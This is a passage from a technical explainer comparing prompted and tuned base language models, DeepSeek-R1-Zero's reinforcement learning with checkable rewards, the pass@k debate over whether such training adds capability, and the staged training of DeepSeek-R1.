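URIAL beat tuning on first answers only for the Mistral and Llama 2 models in the top two rows, which Lin and colleagues had used in their own study. It fell well behind for newer models. Between Llama 2 and Llama 3, the prompted 70B base model's first-answer score hardly changed, while the tuned version's rose by 1.6 points. Meta had improved its tuning, while the prompt stayed the same. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of example answers from that of preference labels, so it is unclear which accounts for the improvement.

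The low follow-up scores partly reflect the prompt, since URIAL's examples contain only single questions. When Zhao and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B two-part examples as well, its follow-up score rose from 5.31 to as much as 6.71, still a point below the tuned version. Adding more single-question examples helped first answers up to somewhere between 10 and 30 examples and then stopped helping. Searching for the best three examples to add to URIAL worked better, and took Llama 3.1 8B from 6.95 to 7.81 on first answers. (They chose those examples by their effect on MT-Bench itself, so part of that gain may not carry over to other requests.)

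They also compared prompting and training more fairly, using the same examples for both. On Mistral 7B v0.2, putting up to 50 examples in the prompt worked about as well for first answers as fine-tuning on them. On Llama 3.1 8B, prompting was better with 3 to 30 examples, and fine-tuning needed 2,000 or more to match the best prompt. Fine-tuning did better on follow-ups for both models, even though the examples contained none. The most likely explanation is that a base model copies the format of its prompt, and a second turn doesn't fit a prompt made up of single exchanges.

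URIAL's published results depended on the sampling settings as well as the prompt. They used a temperature of 0, at which the model always picks the most probable token, and a repetition penalty, which makes tokens it has already used less likely. With the same settings and no examples, the base Mistral 7B v0.2 scored 6.61 on first answers, compared with 7.00 with URIAL. Without examples, the base model's score fell sharply at other settings, while the tuned model did about equally well at all of them. A skilled user can find settings that work for the base model, but the tuned model makes that search unnecessary.

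### What the examples teach

The three examples in the URIAL prompt might show the model how to get from a question to its answer, or only what answers look like. Zhao and colleagues tested this by removing or mismatching parts of the examples. On Mistral 7B v0.2, the full prompt scored 6.99 on first answers, and a prompt with the answers but no questions scored 6.94. Questions without answers scored 5.90, below the 6.52 for no examples at all. Pairing each answer with the wrong question scored lowest, at 5.04. So the examples helped mostly by showing the style of a good answer, though an obvious mismatch between question and answer could mislead the model.

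Hewitt and colleagues found the same pattern in training. They fine-tuned one copy of Llama 2 7B on only the answers from LIMA and another on the full pairs of instructions and answers. In comparisons scored by an AI judge and corrected for its bias toward long answers, the answers-only model won 43.3% of the time, where 50% would mean the two were equally good. The base model without fine-tuning won 2.4% of the time against the model trained on full pairs.

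Their explanation is that the base model can already match answers to requests. They gave it an instruction and two good answers, one written for that instruction and the other for a different one. The base model gave the matching answer the higher probability in 80.4% of cases, compared with 77.4% for the tuned model. A base model fails to answer because it gives a still higher probability to text that isn't an answer, such as another request for a recipe.

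The model didn't even need training on good general-purpose answers to respond to ordinary requests. Hewitt and colleagues trained the same base model on only 571 poems and their titles, and it won 22.9% of comparisons across ordinary requests. When asked how the US states got their names, it replied in plain prose. Training on school maths problems worked about as well, though the model tended to end unrelated answers with the maths dataset's answer marker. Training on chess games didn't work, and the model replied to almost everything with more chess.

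The most striking version had no training. The team wrote three rules by hand that adjust the base model's probabilities at each step:

$$p(w \mid x) = \frac{p_{\text{base}}(w \mid x)\, e^{s(w,x)}}{\sum_{w'} p_{\text{base}}(w' \mid x)\, e^{s(w',x)}}.$$

Here $x$ is the text so far, $w$ is a candidate for the next token, and $s$ is the sum of the scores that the rules give $w$. The first rule raises the score of the token that ends the answer as the answer gets longer. The second applies a fixed change to the scores of 15 tokens, including "I", "We" and an angle bracket from the chat formatting. The third lowers the score of every token already used in the answer. If the base model gives the end token a probability of 2%, the first rule's score has reached 3, and no other rule applies, the weight of that token becomes 0.02 × e³ = 0.40, against 0.98 for all other tokens combined. The chance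 of stopping therefore rises to 29%.

With all three rules, the base model won 24.4% of comparisons. Dropping any one of them cut this to between 10% and 16%. On the log-odds scale from the previous sections, a 2.4% win rate is a gap of 3.71 and a 24.4% win rate is a gap of 1.13, so three rules that contain nothing about following instructions closed about 70% of the gap. However, the opponent was a small model fine-tuned on about 1,000 examples, and many of the rule-based answers were coherent but not good. These experiments show that a base model needs very little help to attempt what a user asks, but the MT-Bench scores show that it needs much more to do the job as well as a commercial assistant.

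### Where base models do better

Tuning also has costs beyond the benchmark losses that Ouyang and colleagues called the alignment tax. *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025) compared the base version of Llama 3.1 with four tuned versions on tasks that reward unpredictability. Three of the tuned versions were successive stages of Tülu 3, which helps show where in training the losses occur.

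In the simplest task, each model had to pick a random whole number from 0 to 10 until it had given 1,500 valid replies. The base models' choices were somewhat uneven. The tuned models' choices were at least roughly ten times further from an even spread, and Meta's own tuned version chose 7 most of the time. People also tend to pick 7, and the base models chose it most often too, but by a much smaller margin. When the models wrote ten numbers in a row, the overall spread was more even, but the tuned models avoided repeats. Every tuned model's most common result was a sequence with no repeats, which random draws would produce only about once in 650 tries.

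Predictability is a disadvantage in games against an opponent who can exploit it. West and Potts had each model play rock-paper-scissors and a version of hide-and-seek against a program that read the model's probabilities before each move and chose the best reply. The table gives wins minus losses, in percentage points, for the 70-billion-parameter models.

| Player | Rock-paper-scissors | Hide-and-seek |
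|---|---|---|
| Perfectly random play | 0 | 71.4 |
| Llama 3.1 base | −15.0 | 51.0 |
| Tülu 3 after SFT | −21.3 | 6.2 |
| Tülu 3 after preference training | −34.0 | −30.2 |
| Tülu 3, finished | −33.6 | −33.6 |
| Meta's Llama 3.1 Instruct | −50.1 | −38.0 |

The base model lost at rock-paper-scissors, typically giving its most likely move a probability of about 50% instead of the ideal third. Every tuned version did worse and was more predictable after a win or a tie than after a loss. This is a worst case because the opponent could see the model's probabilities. An assistant with a random number generator could avoid the problem.

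No such tool exists for writing, where West and Potts's evidence is thinner. They collected four-line poems on four everyday topics from the base model and two tuned ones, and people compared the poems in pairs. The base model wrote the most original poem on all four topics but the most pleasant poem on none. It wrote the most preferred poem on one topic, though its typical poem ranked near the bottom for preference. One of its coffee poems was about adenosine and neurotransmitters, while the tuned models wrote about rich aromas and dawn. The comparison was small, with five poems per model on each topic, and it judged models by their best poem. Judging that way is more useful to a writer who will read twenty drafts and keep one than to someone who wants a single decent poem.

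Wang and colleagues measured the trade-off between diversity and quality on ordinary chat requests. They drew ten answers per prompt from Llama 3 8B and from its tuned version, grouped answers that meant the same thing, and scored quality with a reward model. The base model's answers were more diverse, falling into 8.13 groups on average compared with 2.58 for the tuned model, but their average quality score was lower, at 1.28 compared with 7.62.

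The second ratio means little, because only the differences between a reward model's scores are meaningful. Adding 10 to both averages would change the ratio from 5.95 to 1.56. The gap of 6.34 points is more informative. If the scores follow the Bradley-Terry formula, a gap that large means a typical tuned answer would beat a typical base answer more than 99 times in 100. The diversity count is also flawed, because ten different ways of failing to answer can count as ten groups. The base model's answers were surely more varied, but some of that variety was useless.

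A user also can't easily get a base model's variety and its best usability together. URIAL's published scores came from a temperature of 0, at which the model gives the same answer every time. West and Potts sampled their game moves from the model's full range of probabilities, the one setting at which Zhao and colleagues found that URIAL's answers clearly got worse. Wang and colleagues' remedy is to switch between a base model and a tuned model within a single answer. One version uses the base model where it gives no next token a high probability, since several continuations are then plausible, and uses the tuned model for punctuation or for function words such as "and". Their best version scored 21.3% higher on a combined measure of diversity and quality than the best other method they tried that needs no retraining.

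### Why tuned models lose variety

One proposed cause is the taste of the people who label the data. Readers tend to like text that is easy to take in, and familiar text is easy to take in. If labelers lean slightly towards familiar answers, the reward model learns this along with everything else. Write the reward as a quality score $q$ plus a bonus for text that the starting model already finds probable:

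$$r(x,y) = q(x,y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x).$$

Putting this reward into the previous section's best solution to the RLHF objective gives

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\; e^{\,q(x,y)/\beta}.$$

Suppose a user asks for a summer destination, and the starting model gives three equally good suggestions probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. If $\beta$ = 0.02, the InstructGPT value, and $\alpha$ = 0.08, the exponent is 5 and the probabilities become about 92%, 7% and 1%. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, labelers with that $\alpha$ would choose an answer twice as familiar as an equally good alternative only 51.4% of the time. A weak, harmless-looking preference can therefore remove a lot of variety, although the effect should be smaller in practice because real training stops short of the optimum.

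West and Potts's poetry contest offers some support. People's preferences correlated with how pleasant a poem was (a rank correlation of 0.34) but barely with how original it was (−0.08). This support is limited because a pleasant poem isn't necessarily a familiar one, and the contest covered only four topics.

Labelers' taste can't be the whole explanation, because SFT reduces variety before any preference labels are used. More than half of the 70-billion-parameter model's loss in hide-and-seek came at the SFT stage, as did about a third of its loss in rock-paper-scissors. Example answers in a single approved style, like those Zhou and colleagues wrote for LIMA, teach a model to write in that style. Preference training then seems to reduce variety further, though how much depends on the measure. Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, trained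 copies of one model with several preference methods and drew 16 answers per prompt. The methods looked similar on the average of three diversity measures, but on the measure that compares the answers' meanings, preference training generally left less variety than SFT alone.

### Assistant text in the pretraining data

All of these comparisons assume that a base model has learned nothing from anyone's feedback. That is doubtful for DeepSeek-V3-Base, because Guo and colleagues reported that its pretraining data contained answers from OpenAI's models. OpenAI had trained its assistants on human preferences, so V3-Base may have picked up some of what OpenAI's labelers rewarded before DeepSeek did any preference training of its own.

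Feedback that arrives this way is incomplete, because the base model is trained on the finished answers and never on the rejected ones. The process is therefore closer to SFT on borrowed examples than to preference training. Those answers are also a small part of a huge body of text, so they add an assistant's style to the many the model can imitate without making it the default. A prompt like URIAL, which looks just like a transcript of an assistant, is the kind of text most likely to elicit that style. This indirect feedback is therefore more likely to affect tests of prompted base models than tests of unprompted ones.

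Hewitt and colleagues note that it is becoming common for developers to add instruction data to pretraining on purpose, and say they can't rule this out for Llama 2. So they repeated their main experiments on an early OLMo model whose developers had not deliberately included any. Training on answers alone gave nearly the same result, with a win rate of 43.7%. This addresses deliberate additions, but not assistant text that was already on the web.

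GPT-3 is better evidence that the basic effect is real. OpenAI trained it before chat assistants were common, and a few worked examples in the prompt still greatly improved its answers. Forums, exam papers and advice columns contain plenty of questions with answers, so text written by people can be enough to teach a model to answer when prompted. It is less clear how much of the polish in a newer base model's prompted answers comes from such text.

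Zhao and colleagues' comparison ends with Llama 3.1, from 2024, and Wang and colleagues still used Llama 3 and OLMo 2 in 2026, so neither covers the latest base models. Newer models are probably easier to prompt. Olmo 3's base training included instruction data, for example, so it should need less help from a prompt than Llama 2 did. But a good score for such a model would be weak evidence that human feedback is unnecessary, because the developer would have moved some of the later training into an earlier stage. A clean test would pretrain two models on the same text, except that everything written by AI assistants would be removed for one of them, and then give both the same prompt. Without such a test, the doubt about V3-Base also applies to DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which started from it.

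## DeepSeek-R1-Zero: reinforcement learning with checkable rewards only

Unlike prompting, reinforcement learning changes a base model's weights. The Chinese company DeepSeek used it to make R1-Zero, released in January 2025, with a checking program as the only source of reward. R1-Zero solved competition maths problems far better than the conventional assistant DeepSeek had built on the same base, but it handled ordinary requests much worse.

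### How DeepSeek trained it

DeepSeek-R1-Zero started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, which has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them for each token. DeepSeek pretrained the base model on 14.8 trillion tokens, mostly Chinese and English, with a lot of maths and code and some assistant output (discussed in the previous section).

During reinforcement learning, Guo and colleagues put every question in a short template. It described a conversation in which an assistant thinks a problem through and then answers, and it specified one pair of markers for the reasoning and another for the answer. The template serves the same purpose as URIAL but is far shorter and has no worked examples. They kept it bare to see how the reasoning would change without guidance about its content.

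The reward was the equally weighted sum of an accuracy reward and a format reward. The accuracy reward came from comparing a maths answer with a reference, running code against hidden tests, or matching the letter of a multiple-choice option. The format reward was for using the markers. Neither reward restricted the content or language of the reasoning.

Guo and colleagues at DeepSeek list training data of 26,000 maths problems, 17,000 programming contest problems, 8,000 bug fixes, 22,000 science questions and 15,000 logic problems. At each of 10,400 training steps, the model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions. The researchers describe the run as 1.6 passes through the data, which implies a dataset of about 208,000 questions, but the listed problems total 88,000. The run used 512 GPUs for about 198 hours, which they price at $202,000, excluding pretraining.

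### How GRPO turns scores into training

The training algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares each answer with the other answers to the same question. If the $G$ answers in a group get rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the advantage of answer $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

The model then trains to maximise

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} \min\big(\rho_i A_i,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_i, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big), \qquad \rho_i = \frac{\pi(y_i \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(y_i \mid x)}.$$

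$\rho_i$ is the answer's current probability divided by its probability when the model wrote it. Training raises the answer's probability if its advantage is positive and lowers it if the advantage is negative. Clipping keeps a single batch from changing the probability too much, and the last term is the usual penalty for drifting from a reference model.

Suppose the model writes a group of four answers to a maths problem. The first is correct and in plain English. The second is also correct, but it switches to Chinese halfway through and then back. The third is wrong but neatly written, and the fourth is wrong and hard to follow. The accuracy rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0, with a mean and standard deviation of 0.5, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. If all four answers use the markers, each reward goes up by 1 and the advantages stay the same.

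A correct answer in mixed languages therefore gets the same reinforcement as one in plain English, and a neat wrong answer is discouraged as much as a messy one. A human labeller would almost certainly have preferred the plain English answer, but the checker doesn't take language into account. If switching languages improves accuracy even slightly, training will favour it. If switching has no effect on accuracy, the reward doesn't consistently encourage or discourage it, so its frequency can drift.

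The drift penalty might have held the model closer to ordinary prose, but DeepSeek gave it a weight $\beta$ of only 0.001. DeepSeek also replaced the reference model every 400 steps with the latest version of the model in training, so the reference could move far from V3-Base over 10,400 steps. Guo and colleagues did this to let the model explore during a long run.

Comparing answers within a group also determines which problems the model learns from. If one answer in 16 is correct, its advantage is +3.87 and each wrong answer gets −0.26, so a rare success on a hard problem has a large effect. If all 16 are wrong or all 16 are right, the accuracy rewards are identical and the model learns nothing from the problem, except perhaps formatting. A model trained this way can only build on answers it already produces occasionally, which is central to the dispute over whether such training adds capability.

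GRPO's main attraction is that it takes less compute than PPO, the algorithm behind InstructGPT. PPO needs a second network, usually about as large as the model itself, to predict the final reward from a partial answer. This prediction is especially hard for long chains of thought, because the model may later retract what it has written. In a test on a 16-billion-parameter model, Guo and colleagues found that PPO at its usual settings did considerably worse than GRPO, but nearly matched it after careful tuning.

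### What R1-Zero could do

R1-Zero's average accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a 30-problem contest for strong high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. When the model answered each problem several times and DeepSeek took the most common answer, the score reached 86.7%. Both final scores are well above the average human competitor's. In programming contests on the Codeforces site, R1-Zero did better than about 80% of human entrants.

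*DeepSeek-R1* also reports scores for DeepSeek-V3, the assistant that DeepSeek made from the same base model with SFT and a more common kind of reinforcement learning, so the two training methods can be compared. The table gives percentages.

| Benchmark | V3-Base | V3 (assistant) | R1-Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition maths) | 15.6 | 39.2 | 77.9 |
| CNMO 2024 (Chinese maths olympiad) | not given | 43.2 | 88.1 |
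| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | not given | 59.1 | 75.8 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming contests) | not given | 36.2 | 50.0 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 87.1 | 88.5 | 88.8 |
| IF-Eval (explicit instructions about form) | 58.6 | 86.1 | 46.6 |
| Aider-Polyglot (code editing) | not given | 49.6 | 12.2 |
| ArenaHard (open-ended requests, AI judge) | not given | 85.5 | 53.6 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (open-ended requests, AI judge) | not given | 70.0 | 24.7 |

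R1-Zero scored much higher than the other two models on hard problems with checkable answers, but much lower on following instructions. All three scored nearly the same on general knowledge, similar to how RLHF hardly changed GPT-4's exam average.

In the IF-Eval row, the most informative one for usability, R1-Zero scored 12 points lower than its base model. A lack of human feedback alone should have left the score about the same. Unless DeepSeek prompted the two models differently, the training seems to have made the model worse at following instructions, probably because it rewarded only one format for 10,400 steps. The low Aider score may have a similar cause, since that test requires code changes in a strict format.

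The model could have memorised AIME 2024 problems, because the exam took place before V3-Base's knowledge cutoff of July 2024. DeepSeek removed about six million maths texts from the training data that shared a run of ten words or symbols with a test question or its solution, but concedes that this misses paraphrases. The Chinese olympiad is better evidence of mathematical ability because it took place after the cutoff, and R1-Zero more than doubled V3's score on it.

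The model's answers also grew steadily longer during training, up to thousands of tokens, as it tried alternatives and rechecked its work. Three researchers picked ten words that signal reflection, including "wait", "mistake" and "verify", and the count of those words rose five- to sevenfold over the run. Part of that rise may only reflect the longer answers. In one much-quoted example, an intermediate version of the model working on an equation with nested square roots wrote "Wait, wait. Wait.", announced an "aha moment" and started again.

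Guo and colleagues treat this as a sign that the model had developed new strategies by itself. The timing suggests that a higher limit on answer length also contributed, by giving the model more room to stop and start again. "Wait" was almost absent early in training and became common only after step 8,000. At step 8,200, DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of an answer from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, and Guo and colleagues say that accuracy and length both jumped as a result.

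The habit of checking may also have come from pretraining. V3-Base was trained on a great deal of written reasoning, and Guo and colleagues say this enabled it to produce plausible solutions, from which reinforcement learning could select. To test whether such training needs text from earlier reasoning models, they repeated the method on Qwen2-Math-7B, which Alibaba had released in August 2024, a month before OpenAI's first reasoning model. It reached 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for the ordinary tuned version. So the method doesn't depend on imitating an earlier reasoning model, though it does need a capable base model. DeepSeek's early attempts with general models of 7 and 16 billion parameters failed because their answers got longer and more repetitive without improving.

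### The defects DeepSeek reported

Guo and colleagues report four problems with R1-Zero. Its reasoning was hard to read. It sometimes mixed English and Chinese within one chain of thought, which they attribute to the multilingual pretraining data. It was weak at writing and open-domain questions because the training covered only reasoning tasks. Its closing summary gave only the final answer, without the short explanation a user would expect.

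All four follow easily from a reward that depended only on the final answer and the markers.

The evidence for these costs is uneven, however. The instruction-following and open-ended scores measure the weakness outside reasoning, but even these are imperfect evidence. On the open-ended tests, DeepSeek showed the AI judge only the closing summary, to avoid favoring long answers. A model that puts nearly everything in its chain of thought and little in its summary will therefore look worse to the judge than to a user who can read both.

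The paper gives almost no quantitative evidence of R1-Zero's poor readability. It does not report what share of answers readers could not follow, how often the model mixed languages, or any test with readers. Its one graph of language consistency during training comes from a distilled 7-billion-parameter model. DeepSeek must have had some relevant data, because it discarded samples with wrong answers, repetition or mixed languages when it collected R1-Zero's reasoning to train the next model. A count of the discards would have been a fair first measure. Thousands of samples passed the filter, so the problem was far from universal.

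### ARC Prize's case for R1-Zero over R1

ARC Prize's *An Analysis of DeepSeek's R1-Zero and R1* (2025) argued within days of the models' release that R1-Zero mattered more than DeepSeek-R1, the finished assistant that most users cared about. ARC Prize is a foundation that runs ARC-AGI-1, a benchmark of puzzles designed to resist memorisation.

ARC Prize argues that developers can improve reasoning models by adding human-labelled chains of thought, searching among possible next steps, or sampling many whole solutions. The last two take more computing, which developers can buy. Human labelling is slow and limits a model to subjects where experts have produced labels. If R1-Zero reasons as well as R1 without any labelled reasoning, developers can avoid that limit and improve models by spending more on computing alone. ARC Prize called R1-Zero a prototype for scaling with "zero human bottlenecks".

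Its test results were as follows.

| Model | ARC-AGI-1 score | Average tokens per task | Average cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 14% | 11,000 | $0.11 |
| R1 | 15.8% | 6,000 | $0.06 |
| OpenAI o1, low setting | 20.5% | 7,000 | $0.43 |
| OpenAI o1, high setting | 35% | 22,000 | $1.31 |

The two DeepSeek models scored nearly the same, and ARC Prize noted that their AIME scores were also close, at 71% and 76%. The current version of the paper puts them even closer, at 77.9% and 79.8%. ARC Prize also found "little to no evidence of incoherence" in R1-Zero's output on these puzzles. It concluded that labelled reasoning is unnecessary for accurate and legible chains of thought where answers are easy to verify, but still necessary for reasoning across a wide range of subjects.

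ARC Prize's scores support this reasonably well for accuracy. But R1-Zero needed nearly twice as many tokens as R1 to reach a slightly lower score, so the human-guided stages did shorten the reasoning. The observation about legibility is an informal impression from one kind of puzzle, which ARC Prize says resembles R1-Zero's training tasks. It suggests that the legibility problem DeepSeek reported varies with the task. A later section covers attempts to measure that problem.

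People still had to supply R1-Zero's problems and checkers, so "zero human bottlenecks" is an overstatement even for maths. Problems and checkers take less human work than labelled reasoning, because the model can attempt each problem any number of times, but they exist only for some subjects. Guo and colleagues say they know of no reliable automatic reward for writing, and open-ended writing and brainstorming made up more than half of the customer requests in the InstructGPT study. R1-Zero removes the need for human labels only where a program can judge the answers instead, which is a large and valuable area but a minority of what people ask assistants to do.

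### Did the training add capability?

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argued in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that gains of this kind mostly come from making a base model's existing good answers more frequent. On this view, the rise from 15.6% to 77.9% is a smaller gain in capability than it looks. The dispute is over how much of the improvement comes from pretraining and how much from reinforcement learning, and neither side attributes any of it to human preference labels.

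Their measure is pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. To estimate it, they draw $n$ answers to a problem, count the $c$ correct ones, and compute the chance that a random choice of $k$ would include at least one of them:

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\bigg/\binom{n}{k}.$$

Training can raise a model's average score on a single attempt while reducing the number of problems it can solve over many attempts. Suppose a base model solves one problem in 5% of attempts and another in 2%. After training, it solves the easier one in 90% of attempts and the harder one never. Its average score on a single attempt rises from 3.5% to 45%. But with 256 attempts, the base model would almost certainly solve both problems, while the trained model would solve only the easier one.

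Yue and colleagues found this pattern across maths, code and visual problems, mostly with Qwen2.5 models of 7 to 32 billion parameters. Trained models did better when $k$ was small, but base models overtook them at tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of science and maths problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at 128 attempts. In one of their own training runs, they tracked a 7-billion-parameter model during GRPO.

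| Training steps | Omni-MATH test, pass@1 | Omni-MATH test, pass@256 | MATH500, pass@1 | MATH500, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

They also found that a 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 AIME 2024 problems at least once, while the trained version solved 19, all of which were among those 23. By contrast, a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, meaning it was trained on R1's written reasoning, beat its base at every value of $k$, presumably because it had learned methods from a stronger teacher. In DeepSeek's own tests, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model reached 47.0% on AIME 2024 through large-scale reinforcement learning and 72.6% through distillation from R1.

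These results are good evidence that training mostly raises the odds of answers the base model could already produce, but weaker evidence that it shrinks the set of problems the model can solve. When Yue and colleagues compared six reinforcement learning algorithms, all six raised pass@256 slightly above the base model's on MATH500, and three did so on Omni-MATH. The clear losses came with longer training. Their most direct evidence that the base model could have written the trained model's reasoning is how probable that reasoning was under the base model, which they measured for only two problems.

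### The replies up to 2026

One objection is that a model can reach the right answer by a lucky guess. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that picked numbers at random would have a 64% chance of hitting any given answer within 1,024 tries. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) therefore proposed CoT-Pass@K, which requires correct reasoning as well as a correct answer. It compared a Qwen2.5 32-billion-parameter base model with DAPO-32B, a version trained by reinforcement learning, and found that the trained model scored higher on this measure at every value of $k$ up to 1,024. Yue and colleagues had tested the same trained model on final answers alone and found that the base model overtook it as $k$ increased.

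Yue and colleagues anticipated this objection and read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. The base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 problems on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and for 5 of 6 on AIME, where guessing matters more. They also removed the AIME problems that a model could guess without reasoning, which left 18, and the curves looked similar. These careful hand checks show that base models often solve hard problems through sound reasoning, but they cover too few problems to settle which model does so on more of them. Code is a better test because a guess will almost never pass a full set of unit tests, and Yue and colleagues found the same crossing curves there.

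*RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) poses a more serious challenge because it trained a model to solve problems that it initially could not solve at all. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model failed all 128 attempts at each puzzle in a family of artificial programming puzzles, but solved every puzzle after training in stages. This refutes any claim that reinforcement learning can never go beyond its starting model in practice. However, the starting model had already been tuned as an assistant, and the puzzles were similar enough for one strategy to solve the whole family. The staging was probably also a major reason for the success, since with an all-or-nothing reward GRPO would have had almost nothing to reinforce at first.

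*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) found a smaller effect of the same kind in standard training. Some problems that the base model had missed in all 256 attempts became solvable, but others that it could solve became unsolvable, so the total number of solvable problems hid the gains. When the researchers trained only on problems with no successes in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's. Such problems aren't necessarily impossible, so later attempts could still produce an occasional success to learn from. Training on problems the model already solved more often could lower pass@256. This fits the late losses in Yue and colleagues' table, and suggests that developers could avoid much of the narrowing by choosing training problems better. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) similarly argues that the harm falls on problems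 where the base model has a correct answer that isn't its most common one. Repeated attempts are also most useful on those problems.

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) gives a plausible explanation of how a model trained only by reinforcing its own successes could learn to solve something new. If a solution takes 50 steps and the model gets each step right 80% of the time, the whole chain succeeds about once in 70,000 attempts. If training on shorter problems raises the accuracy of each step to 98%, the chain succeeds 36% of the time. The base model could already do every step, but it was unlikely to produce the full solution in any practical number of samples. On this view, both sides are describing the same process, one at the level of single steps and the other at the level of whole solutions.

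Evidence for the sceptical side has also grown. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) took 29 GSM8K problems that a small Qwen maths model got wrong before reinforcement learning and solved after it. The original model solved all 29 within 64 attempts. Much of the early improvement came from better formatting, and longer training added a modest gain in reasoning. However, GSM8K is easy, so it was unlikely to contain problems beyond the model's reach. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) examined models' internals and concluded that training changes which outputs they produce but leaves their representations of arithmetic errors largely unchanged. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, describes a consensus that reinforcement learning sharpens what a model can already do and may produce new behaviour near the edge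 of its competence. That seems right, though "near the edge" is hard to define before the training has worked or failed.

Whether the sharpening counts as capability depends on what the user can check. A programmer with good tests can sample a base model 256 times and keep the version that passes, so for that person the base model's pass@256 is a real ability. Someone without a checker has to choose among 256 answers, most of them wrong, so for that person a model that is right on the first attempt can do something the base model can't. Taking the most common answer often doesn't help much. On AIME 2024, Guo and colleagues found that voting over 64 samples raised OpenAI's GPT-4o only from 9.3% to 13.4%.

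Yue and colleagues tested neither R1-Zero nor V3-Base, so it is uncertain how much of this applies to R1-Zero. The longest training run they did themselves drew about 460,000 answers from a 7-billion-parameter model, while DeepSeek drew about 5.3 million from a model nearly a hundred times larger. V3-Base's average of 15.6% on AIME also does not show how many of the problems it could solve with repeated attempts. It could have solved about five problems every time and the other 25 never, in which case training taught R1-Zero to solve many problems that V3-Base could not. Or it could have solved every problem about one time in six, in which case 64 attempts would have been enough to solve nearly all of them. A pass@k curve for V3-Base would distinguish these two cases.

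## From R1-Zero to R1: what each added training stage changed

DeepSeek built R1, the assistant it released alongside R1-Zero, to keep R1-Zero's reasoning ability and fix its defects. Training took four stages, and DeepSeek ran the same benchmarks after each one. The scores give only a rough idea of what worked examples, checkers and preferences each contributed, because every stage changed several things at once and because DeepSeek started again from V3-Base instead of training R1-Zero further. It used R1-Zero's reasoning only as text for R1 to imitate.

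### The four stages

The first stage was SFT on what DeepSeek calls cold-start data. R1-Zero generated multiple solutions to each of several thousand problems. DeepSeek kept the correct, readable ones, and annotators and a language model rewrote them in the conversational style mentioned earlier. DeepSeek-V3, the company's conventional assistant, also generated a clear solution to follow each chain of thought, under instructions not to add steps that weren't in the reasoning. *DeepSeek-R1* calls the resulting model Dev1.

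DeepSeek says its motive for rewriting the reasoning was "primarily product-driven". R1-Zero tended to write "we" or avoid pronouns. The rewritten reasoning uses "I" because DeepSeek believed users find a first-person style more engaging. DeepSeek also warned that this style may lead users to trust the model more than they should, since the lively tone mostly reflects DeepSeek's engineering.

DeepSeek says this dataset contained thousands of examples, while Lambert says it contained more than 100,000. The lower figure fits better with DeepSeek's remark that the dataset was too small to preserve all of R1-Zero's reasoning ability.

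In the second stage, DeepSeek produced Dev2 by training Dev1 with reinforcement learning. It used the same kind of checkers as for R1-Zero and added a reward for keeping the chain of thought in one language (covered in the next section).

Dev2 then generated solutions to a larger set of problems, and DeepSeek kept only the correct ones. When a program couldn't check an answer, V3 compared it with a reference answer. DeepSeek also dropped reasoning that contained mixed languages, long paragraphs or blocks of code, because Dev2's output was sometimes chaotic and hard to read. That left about 600,000 reasoning examples. DeepSeek added about 200,000 others, covering tasks such as writing, translation and answering factual questions, many of them reused from V3's SFT data.

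The third stage, SFT on this combined set, produced Dev3. DeepSeek again started from V3-Base rather than the latest checkpoint, which is why *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), an outside study of R1's reasoning, calls the stage a restart. The general examples made up 22% of the set but only about 6% of its text, because maths solutions averaged about 6,100 tokens and general answers about 1,400.

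The last stage, which produced R1, was 1,700 steps of reinforcement learning on Dev3. Checkers scored answers to the reasoning problems throughout. In the final 400 steps, DeepSeek added general requests and scored the answers to them with two reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety.

At an assumed $2 per GPU-hour, training R1 cost $82,000 and creating its SFT data cost $10,000, compared with $202,000 for R1-Zero. The computing used to fix R1-Zero's problems therefore cost less than half as much as training R1-Zero itself. These figures exclude the annotators' pay and the cost of training V3, which supplied rewrites, examples and judgments for R1.

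### Scores after each stage

The table gives percentages, except for Codeforces, where the number is a rating like those used in chess.

| Benchmark | R1-Zero | Dev1 (rewritten examples) | Dev2 (RL with checkers) | Dev3 (800,000 examples) | R1 (mixed RL) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IF-Eval | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
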